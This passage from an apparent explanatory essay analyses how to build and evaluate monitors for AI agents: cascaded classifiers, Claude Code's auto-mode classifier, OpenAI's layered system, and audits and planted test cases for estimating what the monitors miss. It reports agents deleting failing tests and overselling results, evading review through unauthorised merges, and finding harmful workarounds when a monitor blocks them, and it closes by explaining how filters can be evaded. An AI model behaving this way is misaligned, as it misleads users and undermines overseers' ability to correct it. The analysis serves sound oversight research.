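| s ≤ τ₁ | Clears the input |
| τ₁ < s < τ₂ | Sends the input to a more expensive model, whose verdict stands |
| s ≥ τ₂ | Flags the input without consulting the expensive model |

The expensive model therefore reviews only cases where the cheap monitor's score is inconclusive. Some cascades have no upper threshold and escalate everything above τ₁, which simplifies the arithmetic.

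Take the developer with a million runs a day, 100 of them bad. Suppose that lowering the cheap monitor's threshold raises its detection rate from 80% to 95% and its false positive rate from 1% to 5%. Everything it flags goes to a model judge that catches 90% of bad runs and flags 2% of harmless ones. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the rates multiply:

detection rate = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

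false positive rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%.

The next table uses the earlier prices of $0.00054 per run for the cheap monitor and $0.01 for the judge.

| Arrangement | Runs the judge reads | Bad runs flagged, of 100 | Harmless runs flagged | Precision | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 0 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% | $540 |
| Judge alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% | $10,000 |
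| Cascade | 50,090 | 85.5 | 1,000 | 7.9% | $1,041 |

The cascade catches slightly fewer bad runs than either monitor alone, but about one in 13 of its flags is correct. If people review 500 of its flags a day, chosen at random, they find about 39 bad runs, compared with four if the flags come from the stricter cheap monitor.

A 5% false positive rate is workable here because each false alarm costs the developer only one cent, for a judge's verdict. It would be hopeless if every flag went to a person or stopped an agent. The developer could even lower the threshold until the cheap monitor caught 99% of bad runs and flagged 20% of harmless ones. The cascade would then catch 89 bad runs, and the judge would cost $1,500 more a day, or about $420 for each additional bad run caught.

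But the judge doesn't remove every false alarm. With the looser threshold, about 4,000 harmless runs a day would reach people instead of 1,000. That estimate is probably too high, because the newly escalated runs have lower scores and may be easier for the judge to clear. Still, a developer has to check how many false alarms get past the judge before assuming they add almost no work.

Missed bad runs are harder to deal with. Even a perfect judge would raise the cascade's detection rate only to 95%, because five of the 100 bad runs never reach it.

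The developer can send some of these runs to the judge by escalating a random share of what the cheap monitor clears. At 5%, the judge reads another 47,500 runs a day, which costs $475 and nearly doubles the false alarms. It catches one additional bad run every four or five days. This is a poor way to stop individual bad runs, though it may reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the cheap monitor always clears.

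An upper threshold, τ₂, guards against a different mistake, the judge clearing a run that the cheap monitor had good reason to flag. Suppose 70 of the 100 bad runs and 500 of the harmless ones score above τ₂. If the cascade flags all of these without consulting the judge, it catches 92.5 bad runs instead of 85.5 and flags about 1,490 harmless runs instead of 1,000. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a judge is likely to do better on blatant cases than on borderline ones.

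Whether an upper threshold helps depends on which runs score highest. Monitor B in the earlier example gave its highest scores to harmless runs that looked alarming, such as authorised security tests. Flagging those runs directly would bypass the judge, which might have recognised that they were authorised.

### When both monitors make the same mistakes

Two monitors that read the same text often make errors on the same runs, so we can't assume their errors are independent. The table shows how this affects a cascade when the rates of both monitors stay fixed and only the overlap between their errors changes.

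| Overlap between the monitors' errors | Bad runs the cascade flags, of 100 | Harmless runs the cascade flags | Bad runs found if both monitors read everything and either can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 0 | 100 |
| What chance would produce | 85.5 | 1,000 | 99.5 |
| As much as possible | 90 | 19,998 | 95 |

Shared blind spots slightly raise the cascade's detection rate. If the judge's ten misses include the five runs that the cheap monitor cleared, the judge adds only five more misses. Shared false alarms, however, sharply reduce precision. When every harmless run that fools the judge also fools the cheap monitor, the cascade flags 20 times as many harmless runs as multiplying the two false-alarm rates would predict, and its precision falls from 7.9% to 0.4%.

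The last column shows what a cascade gives up. A judge that makes different mistakes from the cheap monitor could find nearly all the bad runs the cheap monitor misses, but only if it reads them. Running both monitors on every run and accepting a flag from either would catch these runs, but it would mean paying for the judge to read everything and would produce 50,000 to 70,000 false alarms a day.

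Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers provides a rare measurement of the overlap between human and automated review, because the testers and auto mode judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
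| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. Some commands presumably looked less dangerous to both people and the classifier. Asking these testers to approve whatever auto mode had allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

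A developer can avoid the independence assumption by testing the judge on the runs that the cheap monitor escalates. The cascade's detection rate is the cheap monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of escalated bad runs that the judge flags. This product is exact no matter how the two monitors' errors overlap. The judge's accuracy on a general benchmark doesn't give that share, because escalated runs are a skewed sample, in which the harmless runs are the ones that look most suspicious.

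### Combining scores

In the two-threshold rule, the judge's verdict replaces the cheap monitor's score. This throws away information when the two monitors notice different things.

Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and the judge gives two runs the same score, one that is 200 times as common among bad runs as among harmless ones. On that evidence alone, each run has about a 2% chance of being bad. The cheap monitor's score for run X is 50 times as common among bad runs, while its score for run Y is only twice as common. If the monitors' errors are independent, the evidence multiplies:

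odds for X = (1 / 9,999) × 50 × 200, or about 1 to 1

odds for Y = (1 / 9,999) × 2 × 200, or about 1 to 25.

Run X has a 50% chance of being bad, and run Y about 4%. Reviewers who can read only one run should open X, but a cascade that keeps only the judge's score ranks them equally. If both monitors react to the same alarming phrase, multiplying their results counts that phrase twice, and the 50% estimate is too high.

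### Cascades that screen conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). They tried to identify conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Such conversations may be proper, so the task was closer to choosing which conversations to examine than to detecting misconduct.

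The researchers trained probes to detect high-stakes cases from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, using synthetic examples written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health conversations and exchanges in which a model used tools. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model found 55%. Neither is accurate enough to act on alone, but the probe used about a millionth of the computation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using such probes as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, at which they catch far more of the high-stakes cases.

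Their cascade sent the cases with the most uncertain probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. It did better than the probe or the language model alone for a given amount of computation. Adding a language model with one billion parameters helped even though it was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different kinds of errors. Averaging worked more consistently than replacing the probe's score with the language model's or taking the higher of the two.

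McKenzie and colleagues treated a case as uncertain if its score was close to the median. This made sense in their tests, where half of the cases were high-stakes and the median fell roughly between those cases and the rest, but it would not suit a developer looking for rare misconduct. If only one run in 10,000 is bad, the median run is harmless. A cascade that escalated the 10% of runs nearest the median would send the judge the runs between the 45th and 55th percentiles and leave out the most suspicious ones. The developer would need to set the thresholds near the top of the score range instead.

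The Gemini cascade uses fixed thresholds and looks for users who ask for help with cyberattacks, a problem closer to misconduct. Kramár and colleagues combined Gemini 2.5 Flash with their ten-token-window probe, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. When the cascade sent 8% of requests to Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, and the margins of uncertainty were wide.

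Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably refers to a stricter setting than the one that consults Flash on 8% of requests. If those requests were of average length, the 8% setting would cost about a twelfth as much as consulting Flash on every request, while a fiftieth corresponds to consulting it on about 2%. Google has since put misuse probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses.

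Anthropic published a similar design, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a review of that month's research, compares it with Google's. Anthropic's probes use all the layers of the model, while Google's use a single middle layer. Anthropic's system checks the user's request together with the model's answer, while Google's checks only the request. Checking both gives a monitor more evidence, because an innocent-looking request can produce a dangerous answer.

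The systems also monitor for different kinds of misuse. Anthropic applied its probes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they did well against people hired to defeat them. Google chose cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble the everyday work of security staff. Known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tested. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the subject as to the design.

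These three cascades screen conversations and requests, not the work of agents. They show that a probe and a language model together can be more accurate than either alone, at a small fraction of the language model's cost. According to the review, neither company's system deals with a model that learns during training to evade its probes.

### The two-stage check in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode applies a cascade to agents' actions and has to decide on each action before it happens. Most of its decisions involve no model. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the user's project. Shell commands, web requests, changes elsewhere on the computer and the creation of subagents (further agents that take on part of a task) go to a classifier.

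Anthropic describes this classifier as one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original version, that runs in up to two stages. The model first decides whether to block or allow the action, answering in a single token under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "allow", the action goes ahead. If it answers "block", it receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second verdict is final. Only the last instruction changes, so the server can reuse nearly all of the computation from the first stage.

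Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter followed by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

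The fast filter would block harmless actions too often to be used alone. If its errors were independent, it would mistakenly block at least one action in 83% of harmless sessions with 20 checked actions, compared with about 8% for the full cascade. The reasoning stage runs on less than a tenth of the checked actions and reverses about 95% of the filter's false alarms.

The reasoning stage also reverses some of the fast filter's correct decisions. The fast filter had flagged about three-fifths of the overreaching actions that the cascade missed, and two-thirds of the missed data leaks, but the reasoning stage then cleared them. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, the reasoning stage lets through roughly one more dangerous action for every 800 mistaken blocks it prevents.

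The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by rewording the instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt. More reasoning gives the model more opportunity to justify a dangerous action as well as to object to it.

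#### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the classification. It removes tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection).

This narrower view also made the classifier more accurate. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read. When Anthropic left out those and the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked things the user had plainly requested. So more evidence doesn't always make a classifier more accurate, particularly if the monitored agent wrote some of it.

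Because of these omissions, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. Subagents create a similar problem, because the instructions they receive come from another agent but look like a user's. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when an agent delegates a task, while the user's original request is still visible, and again when the subagent returns its work.

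A probe covers some of the input that the classifier doesn't receive by scanning tool results before the agent reads them. It adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. An attack then has to get past the probe and persuade the agent to take an action that the classifier accepts. In tests by the evaluation company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about once in 1,100 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the tests provide little evidence of how much the probe and the classifier add.

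Selected extra evidence did help in another test. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the classifier then caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

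Anthropic has also added something like an upper threshold. Users can authorise most actions in auto mode, but the classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This prevents the classifier from mistaking a vague remark for consent when that mistake could be hardest to undo.

#### What the rules let through

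The fixed rules at the bottom of auto mode are also a stage of the cascade, and no model checks the actions they allow. The agent in the earlier tax example edited a file in the user's own project so that a test would pass. Auto mode would allow that edit without running the classifier, which is reasonable because auto mode is meant to prevent irreversible damage. A developer who wanted to detect false claims of success would need another monitor to read those edits.

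Data from real use is encouraging but hard to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out all sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

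### OpenAI's layered system

Auto mode has a few seconds at most to decide on an action. The system that OpenAI described in October 2026 monitors the company's internal agents and can take longer over suspicious cases. It has four automated layers: activation probes (layer 0), a model-based reviewer (layer 1), an investigative agent (layer 2) and an automated investigation (layer 3). Human responders come after these and are meant to intervene before an incident grows.

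The monitors run in order of cost and of the evidence they can use, from probes that read only activations to people who can ask whoever started an experiment what they intended.

Several layers can narrow down heavy traffic gradually. Suppose people can review 500 runs out of a million. Two automated stages would each have to pass on only about 2% of the runs they received, whereas four could each pass on about 15%, so every threshold could be much looser.

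But each additional stage can also miss bad runs. If every stage keeps 95% of the bad runs that reach it, two stages keep 90% and four keep 81%. Four stages keep as many as two only if looser thresholds let each stage keep about 97.5%. A longer chain is therefore most useful when its later stages use new evidence. Stages that repeat the same judgement about the same text add cost but correct few mistakes.

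A later stage can also find evidence that a case is more serious than it first appeared. For example, a reviewer might see only that an agent connected to an unfamiliar server, while an investigating agent discovers that the server belongs to another company. In a cascade that can only clear cases or pass them on, this discovery would make no difference until a person read the case. A system with several alert levels can use the discovery to decide how quickly someone must respond.

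Alert levels also affect what counts as detection. Staff saw a correct alert about OpenAI's agents in June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, and let the evaluation continue. A test that checks only whether a monitor raised any alert would count this as a success. A more useful test records the share of known incidents that reach each level, especially the level at which someone must act. If a cascade flags 90% of incidents but rates half of those as minor, responders will receive urgent alerts for only 45% of incidents.

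OpenAI evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents have the advantage of being real. Replaying one through the whole cascade can show which layer would have missed it, how severe an alert it would have produced, and when the alert would have come. Timing was the most important part of OpenAI's claim about how its August system would have handled the July intrusion.

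OpenAI used the same method for a separate monitor of long-running agent sessions. This monitor reads the entire session instead of judging one action at a time. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the agent continue. A false alarm therefore only pauses the session and briefly takes the user's attention, but the user has to recognise when an alarm is real.

To test this monitor, OpenAI replayed internal tasks in which a model had previously acted against its developers' intentions. With the new safeguards, the system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low severity. The result supports reading whole runs, but the sample was small. If OpenAI designed the safeguards with these cases in mind, the safeguards would probably do less well on misconduct the company has not yet seen.

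## How can one tell what the monitors miss?

Somebody had already noticed all the incidents that OpenAI replayed through its monitors. A developer also needs to know how many bad runs nobody noticed. The monitors' alerts can't provide that number because they cover only what the monitors flagged.

A bad run can escape at three points, and each needs a different check.

| What happened to the bad run | How to measure how often this happens |
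|---|---|
| No monitor read it | Compare the monitors' records with a separate count of agent activity |
| A monitor read it but did not flag it | Review a sample of unflagged runs |
| A monitor flagged it, but a reviewer wrongly dismissed the flag | Review a sample of dismissed flags again |

These losses compound. If monitors read 90% of bad runs and flag 80% of those, and reviewers confirm 70% of the flagged ones, the developer catches about half of all bad runs (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7).

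To measure unread activity, the developer needs a count of requests that doesn't depend on the monitors, such as one from the logs of the servers that run the model. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports outside researchers' estimate that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring before late July 2026. Monitors may read a smaller share of bad runs than of all traffic, because the unread part may contain riskier work.

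Dismissed flags are a good place to look for missed bad runs. In the earlier example, 500 flagged runs chosen at random include about four bad ones. If reviewers miss 30% of the bad ones, about one in 420 dismissed flags is a bad run, compared with one in 49,500 unflagged runs. Reviewing a dismissed flag again is therefore about 120 times as likely to find a missed bad run as reviewing an unflagged run. The second reviewer should have more evidence and should not know the first verdict, or both reviewers may make the same mistake.

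### Auditing unflagged runs

Unflagged runs are harder to check because there are so many of them. The developer in the example has about 990,000 a day. Suppose reviewers open 3,000 of them at random, which takes six days, and find nothing wrong. By the same calculation as for random audits of all traffic, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of unflagged runs are bad. In general, after n clean reviews,

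upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 990 missed bad runs among a day's 990,000. The true number in the example is 20, and the audit can't distinguish 20 from 990.

This leaves the monitor's detection rate almost unknown. Suppose the developer confirms that 80 flagged runs a day are bad. If the monitor misses 20 other bad runs, it catches 80% of the total, but if it misses 990, it catches 7%.

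| Clean reviews of unflagged runs | Time at 500 a day | Most missed bad runs per day | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6 days | 990 | 7% |
| 30,000 | 60 days | 99 | 45% |
| 150,000 | 300 days | 20 | 80% |

A large audit is also likely to find at least one bad run. If the monitors miss 20 bad runs a day, reviewers can expect to find about three in 150,000 reviews. Each bad run found raises the limit, from 3/n with none to about 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

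A model judge makes a large audit affordable. At one cent per run, it can read 150,000 unflagged runs for $1,500. If it wrongly flags 2% of them, people must check about 3,000 false alarms at $10 each, bringing the total to about $31,500. Human review of the whole sample would cost $1.5 million. But the resulting limit covers only the kinds of bad run the judge can detect. If the judge and the people checking its flags together detect only 70% of those, the limit rises to 3 / (0.7 × n).

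Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a model judge to grade about 100,000 simulated conversations for each of five OpenAI models. By the rule of three, a fault that occurs in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

### Working back from the flag rate

It may seem possible to skip the audit and calculate the number of bad runs from the monitor's flags. If the base rate is b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f, the monitor flags a share

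q = b × d + (1 − b) × f

of all runs. Solving for b gives

b = (q − f) / (d − f).

The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, can also estimate the total number of bad runs from a monitor's flags. Subtracting the bad runs that the monitor flagged from this total gives an estimate of how many it missed.

Suppose a monitor flags 1.08% of runs and has an 80% detection rate. The estimate depends heavily on its false positive rate.

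| False positive rate | Estimated base rate | Bad runs in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 0.10% | About 1,000 |
| 1.05% | 0.04% | About 380 |
| 1.08% | 0% | 0 |
| 1.10% | Below zero | Impossible |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate cuts the estimate by more than half. Measuring that rate to within 0.05 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 150,000 harmless runs. The runs also have to resemble current traffic, since a small change in what users ask for can shift the rate by more than that. Errors in the detection rate matter less. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.14%.

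The correction works much better for common faults. If 5% of runs are bad and the true false positive rate is 1.00%, using 1.05% by mistake lowers the estimate only from 5.0% to 4.9%.

The detection rate usually comes from a test set of known bad runs. If agents misbehave in a way that the test set doesn't include and the monitor never flags, the corrected estimate will leave those runs out.

### Reading more where the score is high

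Reviewers can measure the base rate directly with fewer reviews if they concentrate on runs more likely to be bad. Suppose 1,000 of a million runs are bad. The developer sorts the runs into three bands by a cheap monitor's score, and reviewers read 1,000 random runs from each band.

| Score band | Runs | Bad runs | Typical number found in 1,000 reviews | Runs that each review represents | Estimated bad runs |
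|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 10,000 | 800 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 180 | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Lowest 90% | 900,000 | 20 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The reviewers find 82 bad runs in 3,000, or 2.7%. This is 27 times the true rate because they oversampled suspicious runs. To correct for this, the developer weights each bad run by 1/π, where π is the run's chance of being selected. A bad run from the top band counts as 10 and one from the middle band as 90. The weights add up to 980, close to the true total of 1,000 bad runs.

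A simple random sample of 3,000 runs would contain about three bad ones, and its estimate would typically be off by about 580. Using the three bands reduces the typical error to about 200. A simple random sample would need about 24,000 reviews to do as well.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about runs with low or middling scores. Reviewers have a 98% chance of finding no bad runs in the lowest band, and even then, by the rule of three, the band could contain up to 2,700. If they find one, the estimate rises by 900. Weighting therefore helps only to the extent that the score separates bad runs from harmless ones, and misbehaviour that always scores low remains hard to measure.

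OpenAI developed LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) to choose which conversations to evaluate. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, and a logistic classifier turns that list into a probability, much as a linear probe does with activations. LASER combines these classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for evaluation. It is called recursive presumably because the reasoning models' verdicts on one batch can guide the choice of the next.

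A search of this kind is useful for finding examples of a fault, but the number it finds doesn't show how common the fault is. To estimate that, a developer must record each conversation's chance of being selected and keep that chance above zero, because no weighting can make up for conversations that the search always skips.

Oversampling rare cases and then reweighting the results to correct for it is a form of importance sampling, which researchers also use to study models directly. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, compares importance sampling with a method that extrapolates from a model's activations. The task there is simpler than judging a run, because it only involves estimating how often a model outputs a particular rare token.

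A developer that can alter the model can also make the failure more common and work back to its original rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this for models whose behaviour has changed through fine-tuning, a further round of training. The method makes the failure more frequent by reversing the effect of fine-tuning on the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. It then searches for a point where failures are common enough to measure but their rate has not yet begun to level off, and uses the failures sampled there to estimate the original rate. An estimate much higher than the rate reported by the developer's monitors would give the developer reason to suspect that the monitors were missing failures, though the model's inputs in use may also differ from those in the test.

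### Correcting a model's verdicts

In the three-band example, the cheap score only helps to decide which runs people read. Prediction-powered inference, a general theory that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2023, also uses a model's predictions about the runs that nobody reads. In its simplest form,

estimated base rate = average prediction for all runs + average of (correct label − prediction) for the reviewed runs.

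Suppose a model judge marks 1.08% of a million runs as bad, and people review 10,000 of the runs at random. They typically find that the judge wrongly flagged 100 of these and missed two bad ones. Subtracting the 100 false flags from the two misses gives a correction of −98 in 10,000, or −0.98 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 0.10%. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method doesn't rely on error rates from an earlier test, because the reviewers measure the judge's errors on current traffic.

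For rare misconduct, though, the judge can make the estimate worse. The 10,000 reviewed runs include only 10 bad ones but 102 mistakes by the judge, so the correction adds more noise than the predictions remove. The typical error is 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.03 if the developer ignores the judge and counts the bad runs in the sample. Later versions of the method avoid this problem by giving unreliable predictions less weight, but here they would reduce the typical error by only about 3% compared with counting alone.

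The theory is more useful for common faults. If 20% of runs have a fault and the judge is wrong about 5% of runs, with as many false alarms as missed faults, adding its predictions helps about as much as tripling the number of human reviews. For rare faults, the developer gains more by choosing high-scoring runs for review. The developer can also combine the two methods if each correction is weighted according to the run's chance of selection.

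### Two collections of real coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) estimated how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use. Zhang works at Transluce, a research organisation that makes software for analysing agents' behaviour. The study covered about 8,600 sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

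The study used a model judge to look for two behaviours. The first, overselling, is when an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. For example, one agent removed a failing test and then announced that it had converted the tests as asked. The second, which the study calls monitor evasion, is when an agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission, including by merging code into a project's main branch without authorisation.

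The researchers chose these behaviours after reading individual sessions. To build the judge's instructions, they gave Claude Fable an informal description of each behaviour, examples of finished instructions for unrelated behaviours, and annotated sessions that contained the behaviour. Claude Fable drafted a definition, a procedure for deciding, worked examples and an output format. The researchers reviewed this draft and rewrote parts by hand. For the worked examples, they used sessions they had spot-checked and kept separate.

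For each session, the judge recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production. The researchers devoted two steps of their checking procedure to avoiding false positives among these cases.

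| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The judge's false positives cannot outnumber its flags, so the low rates at Transluce mean that it wrongly marked at most about 0.1% of the harmless sessions there as severe. If it was equally reliable on SWE-chat, nearly all of the roughly 2% it flagged there would be real. It may not have been, because users in the two collections could differ in how they phrase requests and what they allow an agent to do.

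Checking severe verdicts for false positives makes the judge's flags more reliable, but finding missed cases would require reviewing sessions the judge cleared. The true rates could therefore be higher than the published ones. Even if the judge recognises every case and found no monitor evasion at Transluce, the true rate there could still be as high as 0.08% by the rule of three.

The gap between the collections also shows why a developer shouldn't borrow someone else's base rate. In a million sessions, a 2% rate would mean 20,000 severe cases, while a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether the models, the tasks or the users caused the gap.

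Sheahan and Carroll tested how well the rates of problems in one set of conversations predict the rates in another. They had newer OpenAI models write the final reply in conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. A model judge graded these replies for 19 kinds of problem, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with estimates from at least 200,000 real conversations per model. For three recent models, the predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones. But for the six kinds of problem most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Both sets of rates could also be too low if the judges behind them miss the same problems.

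### Planted test cases

Airports can measure how often screeners miss threats without waiting for a real one to get through. Software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener should report it as if it were real, and learns afterwards that it was a test. Since the airport knows how many images the software inserted, it can calculate the share that screeners found.

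A developer can similarly plant bad runs among its agents' real ones. Apollo Research tested auto mode this way, by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Planted runs can expose all three kinds of miss if the developer plants them in every setting where its agents work and follows each one to the end. Suppose it plants 100 such runs.

| What happens to the planted runs | Number |
|---|---|
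| No monitor reads them | 10 |
| A monitor reads them but does not flag them | 18 |
| A monitor flags them, but a reviewer dismisses the flag | 14 |
| A reviewer confirms the flag | 58 |

Extending coverage would catch at most the 10 runs that never reached a monitor. The other 32 missed runs reached one and still escaped detection. With a sample of only 100, a 58% success rate could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 67%. More cases would narrow the range.

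When developers estimate a monitor's miss rate by planting cases of misconduct, the estimate's precision depends on the number of planted cases, not on how rare real misconduct is. A developer that plants 300 cases and catches them all can be 95% confident that its system misses no more than 1% of such cases. If one run in 10,000 is bad, reviewers would have to read about three million randomly chosen runs to collect 300 real bad ones.

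Planting cases can also change how well reviewers perform. In the earlier example, fewer than 1% of flagged runs are bad. If 50 of the day's 500 reviews are planted cases, more than 10% of the runs reviewers see are bad. People tend to find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the measured detection rate may hold only while the planting continues. The developer can keep planting cases to preserve any improvement, but they take up a tenth of the day's reviews.

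The planted cases also have to resemble real misconduct. If a model writes them all, they may share a style that monitors can recognise. Cases based on past incidents are more realistic, but they over-represent the kinds of misconduct that monitors or people have already noticed. Neither set can be used to measure how often misconduct happens in real use, because the developer decides how many cases to plant.

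Planted cases can't measure how well monitors detect behaviour that nobody has foreseen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly presents fixed evaluations as a way to measure known risks, and treats them separately from monitoring during training and deployment. Sheahan and Carroll tracked a problem called "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 Thinking had learned to use its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. Someone designing test cases before that model existed would have had little reason to include this behaviour.

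A developer can look for problems that nobody has named by giving a judge model less specific instructions. Sheahan and Carroll asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to identify anything it considered misaligned in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, without giving it a list of categories. However, this approach also leaves the judge to decide what counts as a problem.

Users' reactions may also point to problems the monitors missed. OpenAI has had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset as the conversation went on, and then consider whether the model had done something wrong. This doesn't require the user to have reported an error. Users repeatedly undoing a coding agent's changes might be a similar signal. But these signals depend on users noticing that something is wrong, and the user in the tax example would have seen every test pass.

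## What happens when the monitored agent adapts?

Using a monitor can change the behaviour it measures, so its detection rate may not last. Suppose agents take ten kinds of shortcut equally often, producing 100 bad runs a day. A cheap monitor flags every instance of eight kinds and none of the other two. The developer penalises flagged runs during training, and the eight kinds become 90% rarer. The next model produces 8 bad runs of those kinds and the same 20 of the other two. Flags have fallen by 90% but bad runs by only 72%. The monitor's detection rate has dropped from 80% to 29% (8 of 28), even though the monitor is unchanged and no agent tried to avoid it.

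A fixed check also treats the same action the same way every time, so anyone who can keep trying can learn what it allows. When a monitor blocks an action, coding agents already try other ways to finish the task, and they may stumble on a harmful one that the monitor allows. Attackers can search for such gaps deliberately. Lowd and Meek showed in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) that an attacker who doesn't know how a spam filter works can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to get past them. Reviewing runs afterward reveals less, because the agent finishes without learning whether anyone will read the record of its run.

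### A spammer against a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes the contest between a spam filter's owner and a spammer as a game. The owner gains from sorting emails correctly and loses from mistakes. The spammer gains from each spam email that gets through but loses something with each change made to disguise it.

Their filter used naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each word in an email:

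score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over all words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

P(word | spam) is the share of spam emails that contain the word. The filter blocks an email if its score is above a threshold, so the spammer looks for the changes that bring the score down to the threshold with the least loss of value. Suppose an email scores 6 points too high, and each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the score by 0.5 and the email's value to the spammer by 1. The spammer must add 12 words. In the experiments a delivered spam email was worth 20, so the spammer still gains 8 by disguising this one. An email that scores 15 points too high would need 30 words, which would take away more value than the email has, so the spammer would do better to leave it alone.

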